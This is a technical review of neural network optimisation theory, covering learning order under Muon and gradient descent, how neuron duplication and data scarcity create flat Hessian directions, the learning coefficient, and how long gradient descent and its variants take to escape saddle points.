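Some functions take few neurons to represent but are hard to learn. In *sparse parity*, each input is a list of D numbers that are 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. The learner is not told which k. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) note in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that a network can represent the target with a number of neurons proportional to k, regardless of D. To learn the target, the network must first receive a gradient signal that distinguishes those k numbers from the others.

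They measure a representation's complexity by the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs to a given accuracy. With R directions and N fresh samples, their bounds suggest that the target becomes detectable when

N · R ≈ D^(k−1),

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For k = 3 and D = 100, the right-hand side is 10,000. A representation with 10 directions would need about 1,000 samples, and one with 100 directions about 100. This relation assumes that information accumulates over training as if the representation were fixed. It means that a network can find a simple function through complex representations, or through simple ones if it has more time.

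Their experiments used k = 3 and between 5 and 11 inputs. Runs from small initial weights showed little or no temporary rise in complexity, which agrees with the view that training stays simple. Complexity summed over training still grew roughly as D², as predicted, so the runs that stayed simple took longer. In a test with 10 inputs, more complex representations always sped up fitting of the training data, but the time needed to do well on test data first fell and then rose as complexity increased. Singh and colleagues suspect that a rich representation lets the output weights fit the training examples before the hidden neurons have found the right inputs.

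### Training that skips the saddles

If embedded saddles help networks to generalise, a training method that avoids them should find worse solutions. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) test this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is an optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update's non-zero singular values are all about 1, which moves the weights at about the same speed along strong and weak directions.

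According to the theory, a simplified version of Muon learns directions in linear networks in the opposite order to gradient descent. Gradient descent learns a direction of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, while simplified Muon takes time proportional to √s. If two directions have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent needs four times as long for the weaker one, and simplified Muon needs twice as long for the stronger one. Simplified Muon learns all directions at the same time and does not pass near the saddles. In linear self-attention, it likewise learns all the heads together.

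Two experiments favour the simpler path:

- A linear network had to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output through a shared hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank 4 that worked for all 49, whereas simplified Muon memorised the 14.
- A two-layer transformer with two softmax heads per layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen. After training with Muon, it did so poorly.

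In the transformer experiments, imposing an order in which the weights learned helped Muon, but presenting the training data in a planned order did not. This supports the claim that the order of learning itself matters, though the tasks are tiny.

A third experiment shows the opposite risk. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST image, whose position revealed the digit, and then tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mostly on the handwritten shape and did better than those trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature and the networks trained with Muon did better. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps only if that feature also generalises. Zhang, Saxe and Latham give the example of ordinary image classifiers, which often recognise objects by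 texture, although shape can generalise better.

Low effective width can also stop training too early. In some two-layer ReLU problems, the neurons gather into a few unhelpful directions even though the global minimum requires neurons pointing in many directions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham cite this as a known danger, as do Xu and colleagues.

### Evidence from transformers

A different objection is that Muon works well in practice, so staged learning may matter little in large models. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, reply that the theory of simplified Muon leaves out the noise from small batches. In the simplest case, Muon keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so components of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same update. With added noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is often wrong and averages about 0.08 for the first component and 0.16 for the second, so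 the second again moves about twice as fast.

The same effect restored the order of learning in an experiment that used small batches to reconstruct a low-rank matrix. The formula for two layers predicts a weaker separation between stages than the experiment showed, and the predicted separation grows with depth.

For larger models, they measured effective rank, a smooth count of the directions that a weight matrix uses. In DeiT-small, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank, and the effective rank of one attention matrix varied by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. In a Llama language model with 162 million parameters, making the batch four times as large raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate with the batch. They took these measurements at the end of training, so the results do not show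 whether either model passed near embedded saddles earlier.

Experiments that vary the initial weights show a stronger link between simplicity and generalisation in transformers, though on artificial tasks. Xu and colleagues describe a transformer trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of four simple arithmetic functions. With large initial weights, the network memorised its training examples. With smaller ones it generalised to new numbers, and with still smaller ones it also generalised to the two missing pairs. The neurons also condensed more strongly with smaller initial weights.

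*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), by contrast, links better generalisation to a weaker preference for simple functions. In transformers, sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours flat regions of the loss, learns the directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent does. The paper names this weaker preference as a key reason that the method generalises better.

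The same paper cites evidence that transformers learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many. That order is consistent with the embedded-saddle account, but also with other explanations. Very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters also learn some functions sooner than others, because the corresponding errors shrink faster. Their loss falls steadily, without plateaus, and their training does not visit saddles.

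## How much of the measured flatness comes from embedding

In most trained networks, embedding probably accounts for only a small share of the flat directions. Large networks usually have far more parameters than their training examples can constrain, and when such a network fits its data perfectly, this excess alone makes most directions flat, whatever the architecture. Embedding is a more plausible explanation when data are plentiful and a small network can compute the target exactly.

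### More parameters than data

For a network with p parameters, C outputs and N training examples, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is

G = (1/N) Σ J_kᵀ A_k J_k, summed over the examples k.

Here J_k is the C × p matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example k. A_k is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, which for squared error is a constant multiple of the identity. A limit on the number of curved directions, known as the rank bound, follows in three steps:

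1. If a small move along v changes none of the C outputs on example k to first order, then J_k v = 0, and that example adds no curvature along v.
2. Each example therefore imposes C linear conditions on v, and all N examples together impose NC.
3. A vector with p entries that has to meet NC linear conditions still has at least p − NC independent solutions. Along each of them, G has zero curvature.

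VGG11 has 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images in ten classes. At most 500,000 directions can therefore be curved, so at least 98% of the eigenvalues of G are zero. Papyan attributes the peak at zero to this imbalance, which is even greater for the 10,000 test images.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proved a stronger result for perfect fits. If a network has a smooth activation function, one output and more parameters (p) than examples (N), the settings that fit the data perfectly form a smooth surface of dimension p − N, or there are none. The targets may first need an arbitrarily small change for this to hold. With C outputs the dimension is p − NC, because a perfect fit has to satisfy NC equations and each one normally removes one dimension. At every point of the surface, the Hessian has NC positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero.

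Cooper also proved that perfect fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as examples and the activation function is a smooth version of ReLU. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) adds that such fits probably exist at much smaller widths.

The weak point of this explanation is that the rank bound does not limit the remaining-error part of the Hessian. All the curvature in the 27.5 million directions where G vanishes comes from that part, as does most of the bulk in Papyan's measurements. The shortage of data therefore guarantees a flat Hessian only when the errors are close to zero.

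### Counting flat directions in one network

For comparison, a worked example shows how much flatness embedding guarantees. Take a network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden tanh neurons and 10 outputs, with biases on the hidden neurons only. Each hidden neuron has 784 input weights, a bias and 10 output weights, so the network has 795,000 parameters. Suppose it is at a point obtained by embedding a network with 100 hidden neurons, so both networks compute the same function.

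If some error remains, splitting guarantees one flat direction for each of the 900 added neurons. That is about 0.1% of the parameters.

If the fit is perfect, the 900 surplus neurons can instead have output weights of zero. Each one's 785 input parameters (its weights and bias) can then change without affecting the function, which gives 900 × 785 = 706,500 flat directions, or about 89% of the total.

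Idle neurons add these directions only when the network fits the data perfectly. If some error remains, the loss has a nonzero gradient for almost any choice of their input weights, so the point is no longer critical.

The table compares these counts with the rank bound for the same network. The bound applies to the whole Hessian here because the squared error is zero.

| Source of flatness | Condition | Flat directions | Share of parameters |
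|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Any loss | 900 | 0.1% |
| Idle neurons | Zero loss | 706,500 | 89% |
| Rank bound, 1,000 examples | Zero loss | 785,000 | 99% |
| Rank bound, 60,000 examples | Zero loss | 195,000 | 25% |
| Rank bound, 79,500 examples or more | Zero loss | 0 | 0% |

With 60,000 examples, embedding seems to explain far more of the flatness than the shortage of data does, but only if the targets are unusual. The 100-neuron network has 79,500 parameters, so it can fit typical targets exactly only if there are at most 7,950 examples with ten outputs each. With so few examples, the rank bound guarantees at least 715,500 flat directions in the wide network, more than the idle neurons provide. For typical targets, embedding therefore doesn't increase the number of zero eigenvalues at a perfect fit. It does so only if a small network happens to compute the targets exactly, for example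 because another small network generated them.

The figure of 0.1% counts only eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The copies of a neuron affect the output in the same ways as the original, up to a constant factor, so at a split point the Gauss–Newton part has at most 79,500 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the loss. In the other 715,500 directions, or 90% of the total, the curvature comes only from the remaining-error part and shrinks in proportion to the errors. If the errors are small, a plot of the spectrum would show nearly all of these directions at zero.

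This can happen only if a network is close to an embedded point, and experiments by Martinelli and colleagues suggest that networks with biases seldom end training there.

### Embedding in deeper networks

In networks with more than one hidden layer, embedding may guarantee a much larger share of the measured flatness, even when some error remains. This is because the wider class of embeddings that Zhang and colleagues described in 2022 also allows the connections between copied neurons in neighbouring layers to vary.

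Add a second hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to the example, and suppose that the network computes a function that needs only 100 neurons in each layer. There are now a million connections between the two hidden layers. They have to satisfy two sets of conditions:

- Each of the 1,000 upper neurons must receive the right total weight from each of the 100 groups of lower copies, which makes 100,000 conditions.
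- Each of the 1,000 lower neurons must receive the right total error signal from each of the 100 groups of upper copies, which makes another 100,000.

Of these conditions, 10,000 follow from the others, so 190,000 are independent. This leaves 1,000,000 − 190,000 = 810,000 free directions, which is the number of neurons added in one layer times the number added in the other. The splitting coefficients contribute another 1,800. The total is 811,800 out of 1,796,000 parameters, or about 45%, whereas plain splitting guarantees only 0.1%.

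This estimate is heuristic, but it means that a count based on two-layer networks can badly understate the effect of embedding in deep ones.

### Flatness when data are plentiful

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues answer Cooper by pointing out that embedded points are degenerate even when a network has fewer parameters than data points. The widest network in their curve-fitting experiment had about a dozen parameters and the data set had 50 points, so the rank bound does not guarantee any of the zero eigenvalues that splitting added.

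The same argument applies to global minima. Şimşek and colleagues find that copied and spare neurons produce all the global minima for certain activation functions, given unlimited data from a target that a small network can compute. In that setting, embedding explains every direction in which the network can move without leaving the set of global minima.

These examples show that flatness has causes other than a lack of data, but not that embedding is the main one in ordinary networks. Arjevani also rejects the rank bound as a full explanation, because the bulk near zero persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the loss averaged over all possible data. His alternative explanation concerns a family of minima in a problem with k round clusters of points. In a nearby, more symmetric version of that problem, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues (29 for 15 clusters) stay clearly above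 zero as the network grows, and returning to the original problem changes them only slightly.

Two of Arjevani's findings count against embedding as the general cause. First, the bulk is already present at random starting weights, where its share of the spectrum approaches 100% as the layers widen. Random weights almost never contain two identical neurons, so splitting cannot have produced it. Second, in a regression problem, Arjevani found groups of equal eigenvalues although the trained weights had only trivial symmetries. Those weights therefore contained no two identical neurons, because swapping such a pair leaves the weights unchanged, which is a non-trivial symmetry.

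Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for deep linear networks. They computed full Hessians in double precision on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 64 inputs, and varied the number of examples. The data affected the number of non-zero eigenvalues only through the number of independent directions the inputs covered. Once the examples covered all of these directions, more data added no curved directions to the loss.

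They also found a formula for the number of zero eigenvalues. It equals the number of weights in a smaller network, formed by subtracting the size of the smallest layer from the size of every layer, including the input and output. A linear network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs therefore has 774 × 990 = 766,260 zero eigenvalues out of 794,000, or about 97%, even when some error remains.

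Activation functions turn most of these zeros into small non-zero values. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, Singh and colleagues kept only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts and rebuilt the Hessian with an error of 0.002%, so those directions contained nearly all the measurable curvature. A network that behaves roughly like a linear one can therefore have a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero without any duplicated neurons.

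The boundary between this explanation and embedding depends partly on definitions. In a linear network, any neuron whose input weights are a linear combination of the others' is redundant, so surplus width always creates redundant neurons. With tanh neurons, only exact copies and neurons with constant outputs are redundant in this way.

### Rescaling, inactive neurons and depth

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) offers continuous symmetries as a structural explanation for the bulk. But in a fully connected ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry gives only one flat direction per hidden neuron, or 1,000 in the two-layer example. Splitting gives about as many when some error remains.

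ReLU neurons that are inactive on every training example contribute much more, because all their weights can change slightly without affecting the training loss. In the example, each inactive neuron adds 795 flat directions, so 100 of them would make 10% of all directions flat. Such a network computes the same training outputs as one without those neurons, so one could also attribute this flatness to embedding, though splitting does not produce it.

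A tanh neuron can have a similar effect if its weighted sum is so large that its output is close to 1 or −1 on every example. Small changes to its input weights then hardly change its output, though its output weights still matter because the neuron acts as a bias for the layer above.

Depth also affects the Hessian's spectrum. A chain of L single weights with input 1 and target 1 has loss ½(w_L ⋯ w_1 − 1)². When all the weights equal 1, every entry of the Hessian is 1, so one eigenvalue is L and the other L − 1 are zero. Each weight affects the output in the same way, and their contributions to the curvature add up.

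*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for deep linear networks. The proof uses perfectly balanced data, in which no input direction varies more than another and the relationships to be learned are equally strong. The non-zero eigenvalues still form two clusters, and in a network with L layers, those in the upper cluster are about L times as large as those in the lower one. The larger eigenvalues correspond to changes that every layer can make, and the smaller ones to changes that only the first or last layer can make. Simulations with two to seven layers matched the predicted ratio.

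This result shows that a gap in the spectrum can occur without uneven data. It explains little about the flat directions, because Deng and colleagues deliberately set the zero eigenvalues aside. A ratio of seven in a seven-layer network is also far too small to account for the measured spectra, where the largest eigenvalues are often thousands of times greater than typical ones.

### The learning coefficient

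The number of zero eigenvalues is a coarse measure of flatness because it includes both directions in which the loss is constant and directions in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance. Both kinds occur at embedded points with a perfect fit.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima, uses a finer measure called the learning coefficient. Near a minimum, the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as a power of ε as ε approaches zero. The learning coefficient is the exponent. A smaller coefficient means that more of the nearby settings are almost as good as the minimum.

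For example, if the loss is x² + y⁴, x can vary by about ε^(1/2) and y by about ε^(1/4). The area is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the coefficient is ¾.

| Loss near the origin | Zero eigenvalues | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | ¾ |
| x² | 1 | ½ |
| x²y² | 2 | ½ |

The second and third functions have the same Hessian at the origin but different coefficients. The last two have the same coefficient, although one has twice as many zero eigenvalues.

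At the perfect fit in the two-layer example, 706,500 directions are completely flat, so the coefficient is at most half of the remaining 88,500, or 44,250. Without any degeneracy it would be 397,500.

The theory defines the coefficient for the loss averaged over all possible data. Flatness that exists only because the training set is small therefore does not lower it, but duplicated neurons and continuous symmetries do. In this respect, the coefficient is a better measure than the training Hessian of the flatness that embedding is supposed to explain.

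*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) connects the learning coefficient with removable neurons. If a quadratic approximation is exact, the coefficient is half the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes alter the function. The paper studies networks whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power. It proves that if the power is high enough, the number of independent ways falls below its usual maximum exactly where the network has an inactive neuron or two neurons with proportional input weights. At all other parameter settings, rescaling is the only source of exact degeneracy.

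This supports the embedding view for exact degeneracy, though in an artificial setting. With one hidden layer and at most ten neurons per layer, the theorem requires a power above 810. The theorem also does not cover nearly flat directions, which make up most of the measured bulk.

Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient without computing eigenvalues. They add noise to gradient descent so that the parameters move around their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. In units set by the noise strength, a direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to this average, a fourth-order direction adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing. Nearly flat directions, where moving hardly raises the loss, also count as flat, so the estimate depends on the noise level, much as the number of zero eigenvalues depends on a threshold. The estimate is only a total, so researchers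 can't use it to separate flatness caused by duplicated neurons from flatness with other causes.

### Separating the causes

Kühn and Rosenow come close to a direct test by using eigenvectors instead of counts. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, then removed the activation functions from a copy to find the directions in which the linear version would be flat. The rank bound does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues here, because 50,000 training images and nine effective outputs allow 450,000 curved directions, which is more than the number of parameters.

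They also adjusted the inputs so that 100 directions had equal variance and the others had much less, which left the linear version with only 900 strongly curved directions. Of the rest, 383,232 were flat because of the architecture and 26,748 because the inputs varied so little outside those 100 directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 sharpest eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with these flat directions. Its first 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900 curved directions.

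Kühn and Rosenow conclude that nearly all of the bulk comes from the approximate symmetries of the linear network. Their evidence about the bulk is weaker than their strong evidence for where the curvature lies. The flat directions of the linear network make up 99.8% of the parameter space, so even a random vector would overlap with them almost completely. Directions created by neuron splitting could lie in the same space without the test revealing it.

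A more decisive experiment would train networks of several widths on several amounts of data, all with the same simple target, and then examine the flat directions:

1. **Vary the amount of data.** If scarce data cause the flatness, the number of curved directions at a perfect fit should grow in proportion to the number of examples. Embedding and approximate linearity both predict that it levels off.
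2. **Group the neurons by their input weights.** Embedding predicts groups of near-copies, whereas approximate linearity does not require any.
3. **Measure the curvature along the splitting directions.** Transferring output weight within a group should leave the loss almost unchanged, while the same transfer between unrelated neurons should raise it.
4. **Compare the share of the bulk that lies in the splitting directions with the share expected by chance.** In the two-layer example, transferring weight between copies and moving them apart covers up to 90% of the parameter space, so a high overlap alone would mean little.

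Parts of this test have been done. Singh and colleagues varied width and sample size, but their exact results are for linear networks. Kühn and Rosenow compared eigenvectors with the symmetries of a linear network instead of the splitting directions. It would be especially useful to run the full test on networks with small initial weights and on networks with ordinary ones, since small initial weights tend to produce groups of similar neurons. If the bulk looked the same in both, duplicated neurons could not be its main cause.

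## How long gradient descent stays near an embedded point

Researchers have proved that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle but can spend a very long time near one. The first result concerns where training ends if it runs forever, so the effect of embedded points on a real training run depends mostly on how long gradient descent stays near them.

### What the avoidance theorems prove

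The original theorem, in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, applied only to isolated saddles. Embedded saddles usually form lines, so the theorem did not cover them. Panageas and Piliouras removed this restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016).

The proof has three steps:

1. Near a strict saddle, each step of size η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ < 0 by 1 + η|λ|. A run can stay near the saddle forever only if it has essentially no displacement in such directions. The points that meet this condition lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space, so they have zero volume.
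2. A run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface at some step.
3. For almost every step size, the starting points that lead into a zero-volume set after a given number of steps also have zero volume. Combining all possible numbers of steps still gives zero volume.

A line of saddles needs only countably many such surfaces, so the argument covers it too.

Earlier proofs that gradient descent avoids strict saddles required a step size below a limit set by the largest curvature. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) proves it for almost every constant step size, and for a method that chooses each step by testing how far the loss falls. These theorems require the loss to have continuous second derivatives, and the loss of a ReLU network often doesn't. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a similar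 result for gradient flow on one small ReLU network, in the region where its loss is smooth.

The theorems do not extend to all non-strict saddles. Musat and Boumal give the example f(x) = x³, whose slope and curvature are both zero at x = 0. Starting from x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves towards zero and never crosses to the negative side, where the function is lower. The same happens from an interval of starting points. The theorems also do not cover embedded points that remain minima.

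### The escape time at a strict saddle

Suppose that the loss near a saddle changes by −½|λ|y² along a downhill direction, and that training begins at a distance δ from the saddle along it. Under gradient flow dy/dt = |λ|y, so y = δe^(|λ|t). The distance reaches 1 after

t = ln(1/δ) / |λ|.

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and |λ| = 0.01, this is about 1,380 units of time, or about 138,000 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. Starting a thousand times further away only halves the number of steps, whereas ten times as much curvature cuts it to a tenth.

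Gradient descent escapes a steep saddle quickly. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) work through the function x₁² − x₂² with a step size of ¼. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5, so x₂ grows from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in about 34 steps.

The formula also shows that extra negative eigenvalues do little to speed up escape if they shrink as the network widens. When the tanh neuron from the earlier example is split into two equal copies, escape from δ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 310 units of time. With a hundred copies there are 99 negative eigenvalues, each a fiftieth as large. If training starts 10⁻⁶ from the saddle along each direction, the total distance is about 10⁻⁵ and escape takes about 12,900 units. The extra directions reduce the time only logarithmically, while the time is inversely proportional to the curvature. A step size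 that grew with the width could offset the weaker curvature.

### A series of strict saddles

Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles before it reaches a minimum. The number of steps it takes from a random start in a cube grows exponentially with d.

Gradient descent leaves each saddle along a different variable. Until training reaches that saddle, the loss curves upwards along the variable, so gradient descent shrinks the displacement needed to escape later. As a simplified example, suppose the downward curvature at each saddle is γ and the upward curvature along the variables for later saddles is 2γ. If leaving the first saddle takes time T, the second variable is multiplied by e^(−2γT) in the meantime. Growing back to its earlier size takes an extra 2T, so leaving the second saddle takes 3T. The third takes 9T, and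 the tenth takes almost 20,000T.

Perturbed gradient descent prevents this by adding a small random displacement when the gradient is small, unless it has added one recently. Escaping each saddle then takes about the same time, and the total time grows only polynomially with d. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives an example with only two variables and also concludes that randomness is essential for fast escape.

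Neural networks need not behave like these constructed functions. In the two-layer linear networks described earlier, the weights along weaker directions already grow while the network leaves its first saddle, which shortens the delay at the next one. Delays could build up if the inner Hessian is positive at first, pulling copies of a neuron together, and later becomes negative as the errors change. The copies would then start separating from a much smaller distance apart.

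### Saddles with no negative eigenvalue

At a non-strict saddle, the loss falls only at third order or higher. If it falls in proportion to y³, then y grows in proportion to y². With dy/dt = y², the distance reaches 1 after

t = 1/δ − 1.

The table compares this case (dy/dt = y²) with a strict saddle (dy/dt = y) and a saddle where the loss falls at fourth order (dy/dt = y³).

| Starting distance δ | Second order (strict) | Third order | Fourth order |
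|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 10,000 | 50 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 500 billion |

As in the first linear examples, depth creates such saddles because a signal passes through a product of weights. If a chain of L weights has input and target 1 and all its weights start at δ, each weight grows approximately as dw/dt = w^(L−1). The three columns of times therefore correspond to chains of two, three and four weights.

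The origin is the extreme case because every weight in the network is zero there. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result for deep linear networks to losses other than squared error, provided an output of zero is not a local minimum of the loss.

*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* describes much larger sets of degenerate critical points in nonlinear networks. One such set occurs in networks with one output and a smooth activation function σ with σ(0) = 0. At these points, the output weights and all the weights in two other layers are zero. The output bias equals the average target, and the biases from the first zeroed layer up to the last hidden layer are zero. The network therefore gives the average target for every input, as a network with no hidden neurons could.

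The output can depend on the input only if training changes all three zeroed layers at once, which affects the loss only at third order. The Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is positive and comes from the output bias. In a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, such points form sets of about 1.8 million dimensions in a parameter space of 3.8 million. When Cooper described them in 2020, no known theorem guaranteed that gradient descent would avoid them.

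Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, have since proved avoidance for some non-strict saddles. They take the lowest-order term of the loss around the saddle and restrict it to a sphere centred there. Gradient flow almost never converges to the saddle if two conditions hold:

- Wherever this term has a critical point on the sphere with a value of zero or more, it curves downwards along some direction in the sphere.
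- All its critical points on the sphere are isolated.

The origin of a three-weight chain meets both conditions. In wider linear networks, the origin meets the first condition if inputs and targets are correlated. It fails the second because rotating the hidden neurons turns each critical point on the sphere into a continuous family. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the second condition is unnecessary.

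Even if they are right, the theorem would not cover Cooper's sets. The Hessian there has a positive eigenvalue and no negative ones, so the lowest-order term is positive in one direction and zero in the flat ones. The flat directions therefore minimize this term on the sphere, which violates the first condition. The same problem arises at embedded points where a narrow network's minimum has become a non-strict saddle because one copy has no output weight.

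### The first escape in deep nonlinear networks

How long a deep network stays near the origin depends on how many of its layers start with small weights. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the others at an ordinary scale. They call r the critical depth and prove the following scaling law for gradient flow.

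| Critical depth r | Escape time grows as | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | almost none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | 1/ε | ten times longer |
| 4 | 1/ε² | a hundred times longer |

If only the first two layers of a twenty-layer network start small, the delay is therefore only logarithmic. The delay is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector obtained by averaging the input times the target. Γ measures the linear relationship between inputs and targets, and one can compute it before training.

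To leading order, each small layer grows at a rate proportional to Γ times the product of the strengths of the other r − 1 small layers, as in the chain of weights. The hard part is showing that the layers grow together. In a linear network, gradient flow exactly preserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers. With a nonlinear activation function, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's weighted sum. For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³ near zero, which is too small to matter during the first escape.

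Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each critical depth from 2 to 5, they used one MNIST measurement to set the constant, then predicted the escape times for the other initial scales and for CIFAR-10. The predictions agreed closely with the measured times. They found similar agreement when they trained on random batches of real images.

They also tested whether features of the target can cancel in Γ. Across 18 settings, predictions based on Γ had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% for predictions based on the sum of the features' strengths.

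The theory covers only the first escape, in networks with smooth activation functions and one output, and it requires Γ > 0. With one output, all the features that contribute to Γ start growing together in fixed proportions, so they do not emerge one after another during this escape.

Deep ReLU networks have similar escape times. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses the fact that, without biases, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output of an L-layer network by α^L. Near the origin, the direction of the weight vector settles while its length is still small, and then the length grows rapidly. The escape time is proportional to the initial length raised to the power −(L − 2), so halving the initial weights doubles the time with three layers and multiplies it by 16 with six.

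In the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of deeper layers are close to rank one, so one singular value dominates each matrix. The guaranteed level of dominance grows only as the fourth root of the layer's position, so it is weak in networks of ordinary depth. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value emerged towards the end of training.

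If every layer has rank one, the network computes only what a single neuron could, so this escape would lead towards functions of the narrowest network. But Bantzis and colleagues found an exception using eight points on a circle with alternating targets. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, while an escape with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. Wider networks took the faster escape more often.

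These delays at the origin require small initial weights in several layers. A network with weights of ordinary size starts away from the origin, though it may still approach other embedded points later.

### How noise can separate neurons or hold them together

Random displacements shorten the delay by increasing δ, and they help most at non-strict saddles. A displacement of 10⁻³ along the escape direction would halve the 138,000 steps in the earlier example. At a non-strict saddle of third order, the same displacement would cut the time from a million units to about a thousand, if it pointed downhill.

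The guarantees of fast escape that Musat and Boumal review assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of noise from random batches. Two neurons with the same input weights and the same output weights get the same gradient from every batch, so training never separates them.

When two neurons are almost identical, each batch changes the difference between them by an amount roughly proportional to that difference. Suppose each batch multiplies the difference by either 1.55 or 0.55, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected difference grows, as it would at a saddle. But a typical run has about equal numbers of each kind of step, and one of each multiplies the difference by 1.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85, so the difference shrinks.

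Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derived a general condition for this effect. Let y be the distance from the set where the neurons are identical, and D(y) the strength of the noise. In one dimension, training is attracted to the set if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

A saddle with curvature −0.01 thus becomes attractive when D″(0) exceeds 0.02. In experiments with deep networks, Chen and colleagues found that neurons often vanished or became redundant. They also showed that this collapse can help linear networks trained to imitate a teacher perform better on new data.

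The noise strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so lowering the learning rate late in training can make the same saddle repel the neurons again.

On a line of embedded points, the two copies have equal output weights only at c = ½. Elsewhere on the line, each batch generally gives them different gradients, so noise can separate their input weights. *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara, 2020) found that noise can also push the copies towards equal output weights and then keep them there.

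They trained Fukumizu and Amari's two-neuron tanh network on one random input at a time. With an input variance of 1, the two neurons' input weights became nearly equal first, then their output weights. In about 20% of the runs, the neurons stayed nearly identical for an extremely long time. The average escape time was long at variances of about 0.004 and 0.15, and shortest in between.

Changing the input variance also changes the average loss, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of noise. Sato and colleagues attribute the initial attraction to a local minimum of that loss, so not all of the trapping happened at a saddle.

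### Optimisers that take larger steps near saddles

Gradient descent is slow near a saddle because its steps shrink along with the gradient. Amari's natural gradient descent instead multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This can have a large effect on neurons that are almost identical.

Let u be the distance between the input weights of two copies. At an embedded saddle where the copies can separate, the slope of the loss along u is proportional to u. Separating the copies changes the output only at second order, so the corresponding entry of the Fisher matrix is proportional to u². Dividing the slope by this entry gives

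du/dt = k/u, and therefore u² = u₀² + 2kt,

where u₀ is the initial distance and k is a positive constant. The copies reach a distance of 1 after at most 1/(2k), however close together they start. At a surviving minimum k is negative, so the method pulls the copies together faster too.

This calculation ignores interactions with other parameters. In practice, programs also add a small constant to the Fisher matrix to make it invertible. When u² is much smaller than that constant, the distance grows exponentially again, so the starting distance still matters.

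Adam divides each component of the gradient by its recent typical size. Without noise, each step then has a length of about η however small the gradient is, so with η = 0.01 Adam would take roughly a hundred steps in the earlier example instead of 138,000. With random batches, the typical size is mostly noise, so much of this advantage disappears. Adam can still benefit from the noise. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) cites evidence that adaptive methods escape faster because they make the noise near critical points more equal in all directions.

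Adam does not remove every delay, as its long plateaus near non-strict saddles in five-layer linear networks showed.

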